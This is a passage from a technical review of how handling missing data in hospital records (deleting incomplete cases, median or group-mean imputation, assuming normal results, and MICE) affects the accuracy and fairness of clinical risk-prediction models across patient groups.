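The condition allows a value's absence to depend on the value itself. Suppose doctors measure lactate in every patient whose true level is high but in only half of those whose level is low, for reasons that have nothing to do with survival. The data are MNAR, and the complete cases contain too many patients with high lactate. But among patients with a lactate of 1, the death rate is the same whether or not a doctor measured it, so the model learns the right risk for that level. Filling in lactate as if the data were MAR could do worse here.

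The condition fails when death affects whether a record is complete. Take 100 patients with identical predictors, of whom 20 die. If 10 of the 20 die before anyone can draw blood, and 8 of the 80 survivors also lack a result, the complete cases contain 10 deaths among 82 patients. A model fitted to these cases would estimate a risk of 12% instead of 20%.

Excluding incomplete records also requires a model that can fit the true relationship between predictors and outcome. Suppose the risk of death is flat at 5% until lactate reaches 2 and climbs steeply after that. A logistic regression with one weight for lactate can't fit both parts of that curve, so it fits best where it has the most patients. If most of the complete cases have high lactate, predictions for patients with low lactate may be badly wrong, even though the missingness is unrelated to the outcome. A group whose patients mostly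 have low lactate would be affected most.

Hospital data often violate the condition because doctors order tests based on impressions they don't record, and those impressions predict death. Among patients with the same lactate, those a doctor chose to test probably looked sicker. The condition also has to hold within each group. If staff test everyone in group A routinely but test patients in group B only when they look very ill, the complete cases from B will exaggerate B's risk. Complete-case analysis is safest when staff measure the predictors in nearly everyone, in which case it also excludes few people.

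### Why fairness measured on complete cases may not carry over

A model can learn the right risk for every patient and still have misleading group results if the developer tests it only on complete cases. For example, the hospital that flags patients with a predicted risk of 20% or more missed 20 of the 80 deaths in group A, and all 20 were among the 400 patients at 5% risk. If half of those 400 patients have incomplete records and the developer leaves them out of the test, the test set has 70 deaths, of which the model misses 10. The FNR then comes out at 14% instead of 25%, even though the model is the same. If another group has a different share of incomplete records among its low-risk patients, the measured gap in FNR between the two groups will be wrong as well.

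Zhang and Long (2021), in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, worked out how far off a fairness estimate based on complete cases can be. They define a model's error in a group as the average distance between its prediction and the true outcome, and the fairness gap as the absolute difference between two groups' errors. The developer wants to know this gap for everybody but can compute it only for complete cases.

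The usual correction is to weight each complete case by the inverse of its probability of being complete. If one in four patients of a certain kind has a complete record, each of those complete records counts four times. Zhang and Long proved a two-part upper bound on the error that remains in the gap. The first part measures how much the weighted complete cases still differ from the full population of each group, and it is zero if the weights are exactly right. The second part shrinks roughly with the inverse square root of the number of complete cases in each group, so the group with fewer complete cases contributes most of it.

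They also proved a lower bound on the error that remains even with perfect weights, again mostly because of the smaller group. The proof guarantees this bound only with a very small probability (7 in 1,440), but in their simulations the average error was always above it.

With enough data, the upper bound can be useful. In one simulation with 50,000 people in each group, about half of them with complete records, it limited the true gap to between 0 and 0.25, and the true gap was about 0.13. That range is wide, but it rules out an extremely unfair model.

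Zhang and Long then tested the weights on real records with artificially missing values, so they could compare each estimate with the truth. One dataset covers criminal defendants in Florida, and the model predicts whether they will be arrested again within two years. The table gives the average error in the estimated gap between men and women, in percentage points.

| Type of missingness | No weights | True weights | Weights from logistic regression | Weights from a support vector machine |
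|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAR | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| MAR | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 46.5 |
| MNAR | 5.3 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 9.6 |

Under MCAR the complete cases are a representative sample and weighting makes no difference. Under MAR, weights from the logistic regression removed most of the avoidable error, partly because the researchers had used the same kind of formula to remove the data. A developer with real data wouldn't have that advantage. The support vector machine, another kind of classifier, produced weights so poor that the estimate became useless. Under MNAR the unweighted estimate was off by more than 5 points and no estimated weights helped much, because the probability of a complete record depends on unrecorded values.

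In a repeat of the experiment on gene expression data from an Alzheimer's study of 649 patients, the weights helped much less. When data were missing at random (MAR), the true weights reduced the error by only about 4%, and weights from a random forest nearly doubled the error.

Weighting also can't represent people who had no chance of getting into the data. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) warns that when training data leave some people out entirely, an algorithm's fairness may be unpredictable if developers wrongly assume that nobody is missing. A hospital database leaves people out even before anyone applies a filter, since it contains only people who reached the hospital.

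### Deletion compared with imputation

Several machine-learning researchers have asked whether deleting incomplete records or filling them in gives fairer models. Most of their data are not clinical, so the results are at best a hint for hospitals.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used six datasets covering income in the US census, reoffending in Florida, survival on the Titanic, credit card applications, young offenders in Catalonia, and an autism screening questionnaire completed by 704 adults. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people given the favourable prediction. The same team posted an earlier version in 2019 as *Fairness and Missing Values*, so the two papers count as one study.

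In one study, researchers trained six kinds of model on each dataset, once after deleting incomplete rows and once after filling the gaps with the mean or the most common value. They tested both versions on the same people, including those with missing values. Imputation generally made the models more accurate but usually widened the difference between groups. It made random forests more accurate without widening that difference.

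This result does not justify deleting hospital records, because the measure favours models that treat groups alike regardless of need, and a model that gives everyone the same prediction gets a perfect score. In an earlier step of the study, decision trees trained only on the incomplete rows had a group difference of 0.11, compared with 0.20 for trees trained on all rows, but their accuracy was 67% instead of 77%. Having fewer rows explains part of both changes, because trees trained on equally small samples of complete rows also had lower accuracy and smaller group differences. A model that has learned less can therefore look fairer by this measure, which is close to the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues describe.

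Other researchers have interpreted this literature differently. Zhang and Long read the 2019 version as finding no consistent pattern. Jeanselme and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that mean imputation is fairer than complete-case analysis. The group differences that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues measured don't fit this summary well, although their paper does recommend imputation.

In a newer study, *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques*, Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025) compared deletion with three simple forms of imputation on credit, income and reoffending data, and found that deletion was the fairest on average. They didn't include multiple imputation. The general machine-learning evidence therefore gives deletion some support on fairness, but mainly in comparison with crude imputation, and on problems where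 missing a case has very different consequences from failing to predict a death.

### Excluding as few patients as possible

It makes sense to begin with a flow count of how many patients from each group enter and leave at every step. Acitores Cortina and colleagues recommend publishing such numbers before and after filtering, but researchers rarely do. *Reporting of equity in observational epidemiology* reviewed about 320 studies, 96% of which described participants by a social characteristic such as race, sex or education. Only 4% described the people they had lost or excluded in this way, although a recent reporting checklist recommends it.

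Ellen, Matos and colleagues suggest a warning threshold based on the standardised mean difference, which for a group's share of the data is

(p₁ − p₂) / √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 2]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares before and after a step. They treat a value above 0.1 as a possibly meaningful change. The fall in Black patients from 9.1% to 6.1% gives 0.11, so it just crosses the line. But the threshold is a poor guide for very small groups. If a group goes from 1% of the data to 0.5%, it has lost about half its members relative to everyone else, and the formula gives only 0.06. The share of each group that remains, as in the troponin table, is easier to read and doesn't have this weakness. The count should include the outcome rate among excluded patients too, since that was the only sign of trouble in the creatinine example.

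The developer should then check whether the hospital could apply each filter to a new patient at the moment of prediction. The mortality model makes its predictions 24 hours after admission, so requiring a 24-hour stay is reasonable. Requiring a creatinine result is reasonable only if the hospital intends to withhold predictions from patients without one. Requiring six years of records would remove 82% of patients at Cedars-Sinai, and a model that predicts death within seven days does not need that much history.

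Some exclusions are hard to avoid, such as when nobody knows whether a patient had the outcome. Weighting the remaining patients can then restore the balance of the data. In the example of the ten predictors, each of the 349 remaining patients from group B would count 2.9 times and each remaining patient from A 1.7 times, which brings B back to 10%. The model still learns about B from only 349 people, and the weights correct only for the characteristics used to calculate them. Weights can also become extreme. In the troponin data, each of the 11 Hispanic patients would stand in for about 61 people, so one unusual patient could distort the results for the whole group.

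Imputation keeps every patient in the data, but the imputed values may be wrong, and the size of the errors can differ between groups. It is usually the only realistic choice for predictors with many missing values.

The test set should include patients with incomplete records even if the developer trains on complete cases, because the hospital will have to make predictions for them. Making those predictions requires a rule for filling in missing values, which complete-case analysis doesn't provide. According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to testing models on new data, most existing models come without such a rule, and evaluators may have to try several plausible ones.

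## Filling gaps with a single value: medians, group means and assumed normal results

The simplest way to fill the gaps in a variable is to substitute the median or mean of its recorded values. *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for diabetic kidney disease*, a 2025 review, found this method in six of 26 studies.

The method is popular partly because the hospital has to store only one number per variable. *Predicting venous thromboembolism among hospitalized adults* describes a planned model of blood clots in hospital patients. Its developers expect laboratory values to be MNAR, and they accept that multiple imputation may fill gaps in old records more accurately. But multiple imputation would probably require the hospital to run extra models for every prediction, so they plan to use medians and check the results against multiple imputation.

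### Choosing the number

Developers usually prefer the median for laboratory results because a few very high values pull the mean up. Suppose five patients have lactates of 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 9.3. The median is 1.5, but the mean is 3, which is higher than four of the five results. Real results are skewed in the same way. In Pradhan and colleagues' sepsis patients, the median first-day lactate was 2.2 and the middle half of results ran from 1.5 to 3.5, extending almost twice as far above the median as below it.

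The developer should calculate the median from the training data and keep it fixed, as in *Predicting in-hospital mortality after cardiac surgery using machine learning* (2026). *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) warns that a model may fail if the substituted value changes between training and use, for example because someone recalculates it from new patients.

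### Less spread and weaker links

*Machine learning integration of routine inflammatory biomarkers* (2026) fills gaps with the median on the grounds that laboratory values are skewed and that the median preserves the original distribution of the data. Skew is a sound reason to use the median, but filling gaps with any constant changes the distribution, and the median adds a spike of identical values in the middle.

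*Ad-hoc solutions*, part of a textbook on missing data, shows the effect of filling gaps with the mean in daily ozone measurements, 24% of which are missing. The standard deviation fell from 33 to 28.7, and the correlation between ozone and sunlight fell from 0.35 to 0.30.

Both drops depend on m, the share of values that are missing. A patient (or a day) given the mean value adds nothing to the variance, so the new standard deviation is the old one times √(1 − m). For ozone, that factor is √0.76, or 0.87. If the data are MCAR, the correlation with a fully recorded variable shrinks by the same factor. Median substitution has nearly the same effect when the median is close to the mean.

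The damage therefore depends on how much is missing, which can differ between groups. If 30% of group A and 60% of group B lack a lactate result, the correlation between lactate and other variables falls by 16% in A and 37% in B. Lactate then helps the model less in B, even if it is equally important medically in both groups. A model with several predictors can partly make up for this by relying more on variables related to lactate, if those are complete.

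### What happens to one patient's risk

Suppose a model calculates the log-odds of death as −3 + 0.8 × lactate. A patient with a lactate of 4 has log-odds of 0.2, or a predicted risk of 55%. If nobody measured the lactate and the hospital fills in a median of 1.5, the log-odds are −1.8 and the predicted risk is 14%. For a patient whose true lactate is 1, the same substitution raises the predicted risk from 10% to 14%. Everyone without a result gets the same 14%, so the errors are small for healthy patients and large for the sickest ones.

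This can make the FNR differ between groups, depending on which patients lack a result. In the example below, groups A and B each have 500 patients, 100 with a lactate of 4 and 400 with a lactate of 1.5. Each group is missing 120 lactate results. The hospital flags patients with a predicted risk of 20% or more.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate 4, recorded | 80 | 60 |
| Lactate 4, missing | 20 | 40 |
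| Lactate 1.5, recorded | 300 | 320 |
| Lactate 1.5, missing | 100 | 80 |
| Deaths | 112 | 112 |
| Deaths among flagged patients | 44 | 33 |
| FNR | 61% | 71% |

With complete data, the FNR would be 51% in both groups, because 57 of the 112 deaths occur among patients whose true risk is only 14%. Substitution raises it by 10 percentage points in A and 20 in B, although an audit would find 24% of results missing in each group. Missing results make no difference for low-risk patients, because the hospital wouldn't have flagged them anyway. Only missing results among patients whose true risk is above the threshold raise the FNR, and the audit can't count these directly.

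Retraining the model on the filled-in data doesn't solve the problem. The group with a lactate of 1.5, whether recorded or filled in, now includes some seriously ill patients, so the model's predicted risk for that value rises from 14% to about 17%. That is still below the threshold, and too high for patients whose lactate really is 1.5.

A more flexible model can do better. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* proves that, given enough data, a sufficiently flexible model can learn that patients with exactly the substituted value are mostly patients with missing results, and can predict accordingly, so the choice of value stops mattering. *A machine learning framework for multimodal temporal prediction of neurological outcome*, which presents a 2026 model for cardiac arrest survivors, gives a related reason for using medians, noting that models built from decision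 trees are less sensitive to the imputed values than linear models.

The logistic regression above has only one weight for lactate, so it can't single out 1.5 from nearby values such as 1.4 and 1.6. According to *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* (2020), substituting a constant in a linear model doesn't generally give the best possible predictions, even when the variables follow a normal distribution. A hospital that wants a simple, readable model therefore has more reason to worry about which value it substitutes.

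### One average for everyone or one for each group

Group-mean imputation fills a patient's gap with the average of their own group, to account for differences in typical values between groups. Jeanselme and colleagues proved that group means can be worse for the group they are supposed to help than population-mean imputation, which uses the average of all patients.

Their measure is the reconstruction error, the average squared distance between the imputed values and the true values. Take one group, and let m be the mean of its unseen values, V their variance, and c the constant that the developer fills in. For a patient whose true value is X, the error is

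c − X = (c − m) + (m − X)

Squaring this and averaging over all the patients with missing values gives

reconstruction error = (c − m)² + V

The middle term of the square disappears because m − X averages zero. The first term, (c − m)², is the squared bias. V doesn't depend on c, so no constant can reduce the error below V, and whichever of two constants is nearer the mean of the unseen values gives the smaller error.

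The difficulty is that nobody knows the unseen mean. Jeanselme and colleagues describe it with two quantities. The observation rate, α, is the share of the group's patients who have a recorded value. The correlation between being observed and the value, ρ, is positive if patients with higher values are more likely to have a record, negative if they are less likely, and zero if the value makes no difference. If σ is the standard deviation of all the group's values, seen and unseen, then

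unseen mean = observed group mean − ρ × σ / √(α(1 − α))

The developer can count α, but can't calculate ρ from the recorded data.

For example, recorded body mass index values might average 32 in one group and 28 in the whole population. If doctors mostly weigh patients who look overweight, the group's unrecorded values might average only 27. With a standard deviation of 6 and half the values recorded, ρ would then be about 0.42. If the gaps instead have nothing to do with weight, ρ is zero and the group's unrecorded values also average 32.

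| Value filled in | Squared bias if the unseen mean is 27 | Squared bias if the unseen mean is 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean, 32 | 25 | 0 |
| Population mean, 28 | 1 | 16 |

The population mean is better in the first case and the group mean is better in the second, even though the recorded data are identical. The variance V adds the same amount to both rows. If V is 30, the errors in the first case are 55 for the group mean and 31 for the population mean, so choosing the group mean makes the error almost 80% larger.

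The two constants are equally good if the unseen mean is 30, halfway between them. Group-mean imputation is worse if the unseen mean is below 30, meaning the unseen values average more than 2 points below the recorded ones. Jeanselme and colleagues express this condition in terms of ρ, α and σ in their second theorem. If doctors instead tend to miss the heaviest patients, the unseen mean is above 32 and the group mean is always better. The directions are reversed for a group whose recorded average is below the population's.

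Asking clinicians how they order tests is useful even if they can't supply numbers. A developer who learns that doctors mostly weigh patients who look heavy knows the direction of ρ and has reason to doubt the group mean for a group with a high recorded average. If the gaps come from poor access to care that affects everyone in the group regardless of weight, ρ is zero and the group mean is the better choice.

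Choosing between group means and the population mean also affects the gap in reconstruction error between groups. Suppose the group's recorded values average 32 and make up a fifth of all recorded values. For the rest of the patients, recorded and unseen values both average 27, and V is the same for both groups. If the group's unseen mean is 27, group means give a squared bias of 25 for the group and 0 for everyone else, a gap of 25, while the population mean gives 1 for both and so leaves no gap. If the group's unseen mean is 32, group means leave no gap and the population mean leaves a gap of 15. Jeanselme and colleagues' third theorem gives the conditions under which group means widen the gap.

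The same paper tests these ideas on simulated patients, but one result can't be right as described. In the simulation of doctors ordering tests on suspicion, the paper reports an average squared error for the smaller group of 0.02 with population-mean imputation and 0.37 with group means. It uses this to show that group means can do harm. However, every missing value in the simulation is above 0.5 and the population mean is close to 0, so each squared error from population-mean imputation should be about 0.25 or more. The theorems don't depend on the simulation, and the body mass index example shows the same harm with simple arithmetic.

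The theorems concern only reconstruction error, and reducing it doesn't guarantee better predictions either. They also cover only substitution by a mean, so they don't settle whether adding demographic group to MICE helps. In the intensive care data, though, switching from one overall average to separate averages reversed which patients had the higher FNR.

### How much of this applies to medians

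The formula (c − m)² + V holds for any constant c, including a median. Of two medians, the one nearer the mean of the unseen values gives the smaller error, and no median can reduce the error below V.

The formula with ρ and α starts from the observed mean, so its reassuring case doesn't apply to medians. Group medians can be worse than the population median even if the gaps have nothing to do with the values. Suppose a group's lactates have a median of 1.5 and a mean of 2.5, because a few patients have very high results, and the population median is 2. If the gaps in the group are random, the unseen mean is also about 2.5. The group median misses it by 1 and the population median by 0.5.

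Squared error gives a lot of weight to the few patients with extreme values. If the developer uses average absolute error instead, the best constant is the median of the unseen values, and the group median is the right choice when the gaps are random. For a mortality model, the patients with extreme values are often the ones who matter most, and a method with low absolute error can still estimate their values poorly.

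Filling in group medians can also move all of a group's untested patients across a threshold at once. In the model above, the sepsis study's median lactates of 2.5 for non-White patients and 2.2 for White patients give risks of 27% and 22%. A hospital that flags patients at 25% would flag every untested non-White patient and no untested White patient, only because of the filled-in value. If the recorded medians differ because staff wait for stronger signs of illness before testing non-White patients, the difference may not exist among untested patients.

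### Reading "not ordered" as normal

Another option is to assume that a test nobody ordered would have been normal. Sun, Engelhard and colleagues (2024) call this normal-value imputation in *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models*, and fill in the midpoint of the normal range. Their range for lactate is 0.5 to 2.2, so the midpoint is 1.35, which gives a risk of 13% in the model above. They point out that the method works only if doctors skipped the test because they presumed the result would be normal, which is a special case of MNAR.

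Assuming that missing results are normal can work well for patients as a whole. Sun and colleagues used 105,198 hospital stays to predict whether patients on ordinary wards would die or move to intensive care within 12 hours. Five of the 12 laboratory tests were missing about half the time and the other seven about 90% of the time. Among the models that treated each 12-hour period separately, the best results came from first carrying forward the patient's previous result and then filling the remaining gaps with normal values. The researchers compared the models by overall AUC, which can hide differences between groups.

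Carrying results forward is also risky for groups with fewer repeat tests, because an old value makes a patient who is getting worse look healthier than they are.

Some developers use the median on the grounds that an unordered test was probably normal. *Detecting Miscoded Diabetes Diagnosis Codes in Electronic Health Records for Quality Improvement* (2020) fills in the median because it assumes that a missing result is either expected to be normal or clearly reflected in other data. But the median comes from patients whom doctors chose to test, so it can be far from normal. In the sepsis study, the overall median lactate of 2.2 is at the top of Sun and colleagues' normal range. Filling it in gives a risk of 22%, compared with 13% for the midpoint of that range. The median is probably too high for patients whom doctors had good reason not to test, and either value is too low for a seriously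 ill patient whom they overlooked.

Pradhan and colleagues describe normal-value imputation as common and likely to introduce bias. Its fairness depends on whether "not ordered" is equally good evidence of health in every group. In the earlier troponin example, assuming a normal result is correct for about 98% of the untested men and 94% of the untested women, so the rule looks good for both. But it makes every untested patient having a heart attack look healthy, which is 50 of the 100 women having heart attacks and 20 of the 100 men.

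### Reading an unrecorded diagnosis as absent

This kind of substitution often happens by default for diagnoses, because datasets usually code a disease as 1 if the record lists it and 0 otherwise.

Developers often handle missing laboratory tests and missing diagnoses differently in the same project. *Predicting the risk of emergency admission with machine learning* (2018) marked whether each laboratory test was recorded and used multiple imputation (MICE) for body mass index, smoking and alcohol, but counted a disease as present only if the record listed it. *Prevalence and Risk Factors for Opioid-Induced Constipation* (2020), a study of older US veterans, used multiple imputation for laboratory results and also treated unlisted conditions as absent, an assumption it calls common.

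Median substitution has the same effect when a yes/no field is blank. As the cardiac arrest paper notes, the median of such a variable is the more common answer. Most diseases affect a minority of patients, so the filled-in answer is usually "no".

Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients in each of groups A and B have diabetes, and the records list 18 of them in A and 12 in B. The other patients get a 0, for no diabetes. In A, 2 of the 82 patients with a 0 have diabetes (2.4%), and in B, 8 of 88 do (9.1%). If diabetes raises the risk of the outcome, the model underestimates the risk of four times as many diabetic patients in B as in A. It also underestimates the difference in risk between diabetic and other patients, because some patients with a 0 are diabetic.

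### A test with fuller problem lists

Teeple, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, tested how much unrecorded diagnoses matter in an emergency department. They used data from 61,782 visits by 37,196 patients to Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore between October 2016 and October 2017. About 68% of the patients were Black and the rest were non-Hispanic White.

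The researchers rebuilt a version of TriageGO, a tool that several US emergency departments use to help decide how urgently each patient needs care. It consists of three random forests (models that average many decision trees), one each for predicting hospital admission, an emergency procedure, and a critical outcome, meaning death in hospital or direct admission to intensive care. The predictors are age, sex, how the patient arrived, vital signs, the main complaint and the active problem list, where clinicians record a patient's conditions. The list has 1,409 possible conditions, each coded 1 or 0. Race is not a predictor.

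The team trained the models on the problem lists recorded at triage. They then made two copies of the test data, one with the triage lists and one with the lists from the end of the visit, and compared the predictions. The comparison shows what the same models would predict if staff had known more at the start. The team repeated the process on 50 random resamples of the data to estimate the uncertainty.

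At triage, the lists were empty for 35.6% of Black patients' visits and 36.3% of White patients' visits. By the end, the figures were 24.1% and about 20%, so staff had filled in more of the empty lists for White patients. The gain in c-statistic (AUC) ranged from 0.027 to 0.058 across the three outcomes and two groups, and didn't differ significantly by race for any outcome. The table gives the results for hospital admission at a 20% threshold. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags.

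| Measure | Black patients, triage list | Black patients, end-of-visit list | White patients, triage list | White patients, end-of-visit list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.773 | 0.830 | 0.741 | 0.799 |
| FNR | 41.7% | 27.3% | 38.5% | 22.6% |
| False positive rate | 19.9% | 22.6% | 26.4% | 31.6% |

The false negative rate fell substantially in both groups, but slightly more for White patients, so the gap grew from about 3 percentage points to almost 5, though chance could explain that increase. The false positive rate rose by 2.8 points for Black patients and 5.2 for White patients, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Calibration for admission also improved more for White patients, for whom it had been much worse. For the critical outcome, the false positive rate again rose more for White patients, by 1.8 points compared with 1.0, and their accuracy fell slightly more.

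Teeple and colleagues conclude that missing problem-list entries are unlikely to cause large differences between Black and White patients in this model. *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance* (Teeple, 2023), a doctoral dissertation that includes the study, describes the improvement as greater for White patients. The calibration results fit that description, but the AUC results do not, and false positives rose more for White patients, which was not an improvement.

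The main limitation is that some patients developed the added conditions during the visit, so those diagnoses couldn't have been made at triage. The researchers reran the analysis without updating sepsis and acute kidney injury, two important conditions that can start in hospital, and got similar results. They also cite evidence that most cases of both begin before the patient arrives.

The rerun doesn't account for the effect of admission on the diagnosis list. Admitted patients stay longer and see more clinicians, who have more chances to add old diagnoses. A longer list is then partly a result of admission, which is one of the outcomes the models predict, so the gains in AUC probably overstate how much a complete list at triage would help.

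The end-of-visit lists were also still incomplete, perhaps more so for Black patients. Black patients were more likely to leave without being seen (15.1% compared with 12.6%) and to go home from the emergency department (61.9% compared with 51.6%), so staff had fewer opportunities to update their lists. This test can't detect the harm to a group whose diagnoses stay unrecorded throughout the visit. That may be one reason why the result looks milder than in the simulations by Getzen, Long and their co-authors, where removing information harmed predictions more for Black patients. Another possible reason is that most of the hospital's emergency patients in the study were Black. Teeple and colleagues suggest studying hospitals where marginalised patients are a smaller share.

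## Estimating missing values from a patient's other data: multiple imputation and learned models

Median substitution gives the same lactate value to a patient with failing kidneys and low blood pressure as to one whose other results are normal. Methods that estimate each missing value from the rest of the patient's record can do better. But they learn the relationships between tests mainly from the majority of patients, so they can be badly wrong for a small group in which those relationships differ.

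### How MICE fills the gaps

Multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE) is the best-known method of this kind. Austin and colleagues describe the algorithm, which would work as follows on the intensive care data.

1. Fill each gap with the recorded value of a randomly chosen patient. (Some versions start with the mean, according to *Joint modelling rationale for chained equations*.)
2. Take one incomplete variable, such as lactate. Using only the patients who have a lactate result, fit a regression that predicts lactate from all the other variables, including their filled-in values.
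3. Shift the regression's coefficients by random amounts. The less certain the coefficients are, the larger the shifts.
4. For each patient without a lactate result, calculate a predicted lactate from the shifted coefficients, then draw a random value from a normal distribution around that prediction. The draw replaces the earlier guess.
5. Do the same for the next incomplete variable, using the new lactate values, and continue until every incomplete variable has had a turn. This completes one cycle.
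6. Run five to 20 cycles and keep the final values. The result is one completed dataset.
7. Go back to step 1 to produce the next dataset.

If the regression predicts a lactate of 2.4 for a patient, three completed datasets might contain 1.9, 3.1 and 2.2 for that patient.

Normal distributions fit laboratory values poorly. If a patient's predicted lactate is 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, about one draw in ten is negative, which a real lactate cannot be. Predictive mean matching avoids this. It finds perhaps ten patients who have a recorded lactate and whose predicted lactates are closest to this patient's, then copies the recorded value from one of them, chosen at random.

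Austin and colleagues tried both versions on 8,338 patients with heart failure in Ontario. Matching reproduced the skew in glucose, urea and breathing rate, unlike normal draws, but the resulting models of death within a year were almost identical. They created 78 completed datasets, following a rule of thumb that the number should at least equal the percentage of patients with any missing value.

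The developer then fits the prediction model in each completed dataset and averages the coefficients. The variance of an averaged coefficient is

W + (1 + 1/M) × B

where M is the number of datasets, W is the coefficient's average variance within a dataset, and B is its variance between datasets. B is the part that comes from not knowing the missing values. To predict one patient's risk, the hospital completes that patient's record several times, calculates a risk from each version and averages the risks.

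### What random draws add to a best guess

Filling each gap with only the regression's prediction is simpler, but it understates the variable's variance. D'Agostino McGowan, Lotspeich and Hepler (2023), in *The 'Why' behind including 'Y' in your imputation model*, give an example where 37.5% of a variable's values are missing and its true variance is 1.25. Filling the gaps with predictions reduces the variance to 0.875, and using random draws instead restores it to 1.25.

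The spread matters for predictions because risk doesn't rise in a straight line. In the earlier model, the log-odds of death are −3 + 0.8 × lactate. If a patient's other results suggest a 75% chance that the lactate is 1 and a 25% chance that it is 4, the best guess is the average, 1.75, which gives a risk of 17%. The two possible lactates give risks of 10% and 55%, and their weighted average is 21%. A hospital that flags patients at 20% would flag this patient if it averaged the risks over many draws, but not if it used the best guess. A single draw would be worse than either, because the patient's priority would depend on chance.

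### Why MICE relies on MAR

MICE learns the relationship between lactate and the other variables from patients who have a lactate result, then applies it to patients who don't. This is valid if the data are missing at random (MAR), meaning that among patients with the same recorded data, lactate has the same distribution in those who were tested and those who weren't. If doctors order the test because of mottled skin that they don't record, the untested patients have lower lactates than MICE predicts.

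Creating more imputed datasets does not account for the possibility that MAR is false, because the differences between them show only how uncertain the missing values are if MAR holds. Austin and colleagues describe a simple way to explore this possibility by assuming that missing values are shifted up or down compared with recorded ones and trying shifts of different sizes.

The shift can differ by group. Suppose clinicians say that untested patients in group A are mostly well, but staff tend to overlook sick patients in group B. The developer could lower the imputed lactates in A by 0.5, raise those in B by 0.5, and refit the model. If the gap in false negative rates (FNR) barely changes, the conclusion doesn't depend much on MAR. If the gap doubles, the conclusion depends heavily on an assumption that the developer can't test with the recorded data.

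### When tests relate differently in a small group

Even if data are missing at random (MAR), a regression fitted to all patients can estimate missing values badly for a small group. Suppose the result of test B is 2 + A for the majority, where A is the result of another test, but 2 + 0.2A for a minority that makes up 1% of patients. The regression minimises the average squared error across all patients, so the fitted line is close to the majority's 2 + A. If the minority's average A is 3, their average estimated B is about 5, but their true average is 2.6.

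The obvious remedy is to add a yes/no term for group membership, which moves the minority's line up or down but leaves its slope the same as the majority's. The line then passes through the minority's averages, A = 3 and B = 2.6, and predicted B still rises by about 1 for each unit of A.

| Minority patient's A | True B | Pooled regression | With a group term | With group-specific slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
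| 1 | 2.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 7 | 4.6 | 3.0 |

For a patient with an A of 5, the pooled regression overestimates B by 4, and adding a group term reduces the overestimate to 1.6. For a patient with an A of 1, adding the group term makes the estimate worse. Only a regression with a separate slope for the minority estimates B correctly for all three patients.

MICE's random draws don't fix the problem, because they scatter around the wrong prediction. A developer who checked only the overall error would probably miss the problem. If A has a standard deviation of 1 in the minority group, the pooled regression's mistakes in that group add only about 0.06 to the average squared error across all patients.

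The minority may have too few patients to estimate its own slopes. In the intensive care data, each regression has 66 other tests as predictors. A group with 1% of the 36,296 patients has 363 members, and if 60% of them have the test in question, 67 coefficients (66 slopes and an intercept) must be estimated from 218 patients. With about three patients per coefficient, the estimates would be very unreliable. A compromise is to allow separate slopes only for the few relationships that clinicians expect to differ.

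Errors can differ between groups even when the slopes are the same. *Fairness without Imputation* (2021) proves that the best possible imputation can still disadvantage a group when values are missing completely at random within each group. In the theorem, the difference depends on the groups' shares of missing values, their means and their variances. The paper also proves that no imputation method guarantees fairness for every later prediction task.

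### Whether to include race and sex

Estimates of missing values may need to take a patient's group into account for the MAR assumption to hold. If race affects both who gets a test and what the result would be, leaving race out makes the assumption false, and including it might make the assumption true. Austin and colleagues recommend including variables related to missingness for this reason.

They also warn that leaving an interaction out of the imputation model weakens that interaction in the final model. In the example above, a prediction model that let the relationship between A and B differ in the minority would underestimate the difference, because the imputed minority values follow the majority's rule. *Towards clinical AI fairness* (2023) makes the more general point that leaving out a sensitive variable with known clinical relevance can cause bias.

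However, a group term in MICE can backfire in the same way as group means if a group's untested patients differ from its tested ones, although the theorems on group means don't cover MICE. If staff test Black patients only when they look very ill, the term would raise the imputed values of untested Black patients who were less ill.

Evidence from prediction models also suggests that adding group membership doesn't reliably help the group. *When Personalization Harms* (2022) found that race-specific clinical models could perform worse for some groups, such as Black men, and recommended including race only when there is evidence of a gain. This evidence concerns race as a predictor of the outcome, so it applies only indirectly to imputation.

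Race is often missing too, as it was at Cedars-Sinai and Columbia, so the developer may have to impute it before using it to impute anything else. *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* tested imputation methods on 5,309 children treated for staph infections in Atlanta. MICE got race right for 74% of the test children, compared with 84% for both logistic regression and nearest neighbours. MICE is designed to draw values at random instead of choosing the most likely one, which lowers its accuracy. All the methods did worst on Hispanic ethnicity and the "Other" race category.

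Including race in the imputation makes predictions depend on race even if the prediction model has no race variable. With the group term above, two patients with identical records and an A of 5 would get a B of 7 or 4.6 depending on their group, and so different predicted risks. Some hospitals may find this unacceptable, and any hospital that imputes this way should know that its predictions depend on race.

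It seems sensible to run the imputation both with and without the group variables and compare each group's results. If clinicians have a specific reason to expect the relationship between two tests to differ by group, a group-specific slope is more useful than a group term alone.

### Whether to include the outcome

Statisticians usually advise including the outcome, such as death, among the variables that predict the missing values. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues show why this advice holds when missing values are filled in with random draws but not when they are filled in with best guesses. In their example, the outcome rises by exactly 2 for each unit of the incomplete variable. The fitted slope is the covariance of the variable with the outcome divided by the variable's variance, so it is correct only if both are correct or both are wrong by the same factor.

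| How the gaps are filled | Covariance with outcome | Variance | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gaps | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| Best guess, outcome left out | 1.75 | 0.875 | 2.0 |
| Best guess, outcome included | 2.5 | 1.175 | 2.1 |
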